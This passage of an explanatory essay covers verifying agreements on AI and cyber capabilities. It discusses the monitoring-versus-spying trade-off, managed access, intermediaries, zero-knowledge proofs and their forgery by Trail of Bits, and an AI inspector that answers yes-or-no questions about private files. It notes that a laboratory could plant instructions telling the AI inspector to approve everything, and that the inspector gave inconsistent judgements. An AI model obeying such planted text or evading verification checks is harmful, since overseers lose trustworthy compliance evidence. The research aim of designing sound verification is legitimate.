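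Leaking trade secrets would mainly hurt the company's profits, but evidence of the company's purpose can itself be a trade secret. The training rewards that could best reveal that purpose are also among the things a competitor would most like to copy. A competitor would learn much less from a list of the systems the model attacked.

### Daley's warning about better monitoring

Advances in technology may not ease this conflict. Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier. Daley (2026) extends the argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*.

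Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. Each side would check compliance by collecting data on the other's chips, networks and power use. The same data could reveal how often a company runs experiments, how reliable its computers are and how quickly its country could mobilise them in a crisis. Each side could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

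The host therefore restricts the data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Political opponents cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the host's fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because it helps the watcher draw conclusions from the data and may help a cheat evade detection.

Suppose we could measure access on a scale from 0 to 10. The watcher needs at least 6 to be reassured, and the host can safely allow up to 7, so a deal is possible. With better analysis, the watcher needs only 5. But if the watcher can also learn so many more secrets from the same data that the host can safely allow only 4, a deal is no longer possible.

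Daley uses the nuclear test-ban talks to show how political the required level of access can be. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from their measurements. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

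Daley gives no example of better monitoring that ended a deal, and Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the missile limits of the 1970s possible. Satellites let each side see more without asking the other for more access. AI analysis of data the inspected side provides is more worrying, because its effect depends on whether it reveals more about compliance or about everything else. A future model might reconstruct an exploit, or a company's training methods, from logs that look harmless today.

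Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to let the host check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore what they were not supposed to see. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. He also wants joint tests of how well each method detects cheating and how much information it leaks, so that both sides have measurements before they argue about what is adequate.

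### Managed access and trusted intermediaries

Inspections under the INF Treaty are a successful example of managed access. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside but had different warhead configurations. Inspectors used a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. The United States had devised the method to identify banned missiles without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. It worked because the two missiles differed in a physical property that inspectors could measure.

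The pump laboratory could manage access to its files in a similar way. An inspector would pick files at random, and the laboratory would cover the lines that make each exploit work. The inspector would still see the target, the owner's permission, the dates and the recipients, which would be enough to check several of the laboratory's promises. But the covered lines might include code that hides an intruder's traces, which a suspicious inspector would want to see.

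Inspections may also not happen because no one is willing to request them. AMC (2026), a proposal from a research sprint at Uppsala University, notes that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. It suggests that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. This would help accusers who are afraid to speak up, but a trigger with many false alarms could send inspectors mostly to innocent sites.

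An intermediary could see everything and report only whether the host had complied. Coe and Vaynman say that in principle this removes the conflict between transparency and security. But both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a host might not. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues find in *Who Watches?* that inspections between adversaries rely disproportionately on international institutions, and infer that an institution's credibility matters. The embedded assessors at AI companies are intermediaries of a kind, but the companies can remove evidence from the assessors' reports.

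Software can do part of the intermediary's job. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit, with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants could inspect the checking code before it ran on private data from more than one of them, and neither side had to show the other its data. Unlike a human inspector, such code doesn't have to store anything beyond the agreed result.

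The method uses protected areas inside chips, designed to stop outsiders from reading the data during a computation. Harack thinks these are probably good enough for commercial AI, but doubts that they would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

### What zero-knowledge proofs have shown

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In March 2026 Google used one when it announced a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies, with fewer computing resources. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that outsiders could verify the claim without receiving the circuit, the sequence of operations that carries out the attack.

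A checking program ran the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, confirmed the answers and counted the operations. Google then proved that the program had produced these results, without revealing the circuit.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company forged a better result two weeks later by feeding the checking program a circuit that exploited its errors. The resulting proof passed Google's verification but falsely indicated that the circuit used none of the most resource-intensive operations, when it used almost six million. Google fixed the program, and the errors did not affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs replace trust in scientific experts with trust in software and cryptography.

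The secret also lasted only about two months after Google's proof. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published circuits that need similar resources. Gidney, who had devised Google's improvement, explains that the necessary ideas were in the team's earlier papers. He now thinks the team should have published its circuits. A proof draws attention to the problem, and from it other researchers learn that a solution exists and criminals learn whom to threaten for it. The pump laboratory would face the same difficulty if it proved that it had an exploit for a particular pump, because attackers would know where to look.

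*ExTRUST* (2023), from the Technical University of Darmstadt, comes closer to checking a pledge. It uses a related technique to let states compare their stocks of exploits and find any that several of them hold, without revealing the rest. They could then consider disclosing the shared ones. The comparison covers only the exploits each state enters, so a state could leave out its best.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how to prove that an AI model computed an answer correctly while keeping its parameters secret. Such a proof could show which model wrote an exploit, but not the exploit's intended use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in early 2025 these proofs still required enormous extra computation and did not hide a model's design.

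*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs in software audits. The system proves well-defined statements about a computation, and auditors use those statements to judge whether a company complies with the rules.

### An AI inspector that answers yes or no

Auditors often want answers to vaguer questions, such as whether a program does what its makers claim. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a system in which an AI model reads private files and answers an outsider's questions. At the pump laboratory, it would work roughly like this:

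1. The laboratory signs a list of hashes of all the files it offers for inspection, so it cannot change them during the audit.
2. The AI inspector runs in a protected area of a computer, where it can search and read the files.
3. The outsider asks up to about 40 questions. The inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
4. Both the laboratory and the inspector sign a running record of what the inspector read and concluded.

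Each answer is one of four words, so it carries at most 2 bits. Forty answers reveal no more than 80 bits, too few to leak a 256-bit key. But one bit can be a serious leak when the secret is simple. If the outsider asks whether the files contain a working exploit for a certain pump, the answer "true" would help an attacker.

Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers. The system's answer to whether the code implemented what the paper described was yes for 18, partly for two and no for one. When the questioner had a wrong paper, chosen at random, the answer was no for all 21. This is good evidence that an AI inspector can detect a large mismatch between a description and the code.

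The AI inspector was much less consistent on matters of judgement. Three questions concerned whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Of the 63 answers, 18 (29%) changed when the questioner had the wrong paper, although the code was the same. In one case the inspector judged the code complete, but another AI tool with full access found that the source files were empty skeletons. Answers about whether code is "defensive" would probably depend at least as much on how someone asks the question.

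The privacy protection needs more testing too. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so he only simulated the protected area, and the inspector sent what it read to an outside company's AI model. A laboratory could also plant instructions in its files for the inspector to approve everything. The signed record would preserve evidence of this, but the laboratory keeps the full record and shares it only by choice, or perhaps under a court order.

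### Turning purpose into something observable

A zero-knowledge proof needs an exact test that a computer can apply to data. Nobody can write such a test for "this research is defensive", because the answer depends on what people intend and may do later. An AI inspector can assess whether the research is defensive, but it can only give an opinion based on the files. A human inspector or intermediary can also give only an opinion, but may be able to interview the staff.

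A promise never to attack a live system without the owner's signed permission is different, because a computer can check the signatures, names and dates. The pump laboratory could therefore prove that its logs comply without revealing the owners or the exploits. It could make a similar promise to send exploits only to manufacturers on an agreed list.

Even then, the proof would cover only the logs that the laboratory supplied. Someone would still have to confirm that the signatures came from the real owners and that no attacks had been run on machines the logs don't cover. A researcher could also keep all of these promises while planning to sell what they learned from the tests.
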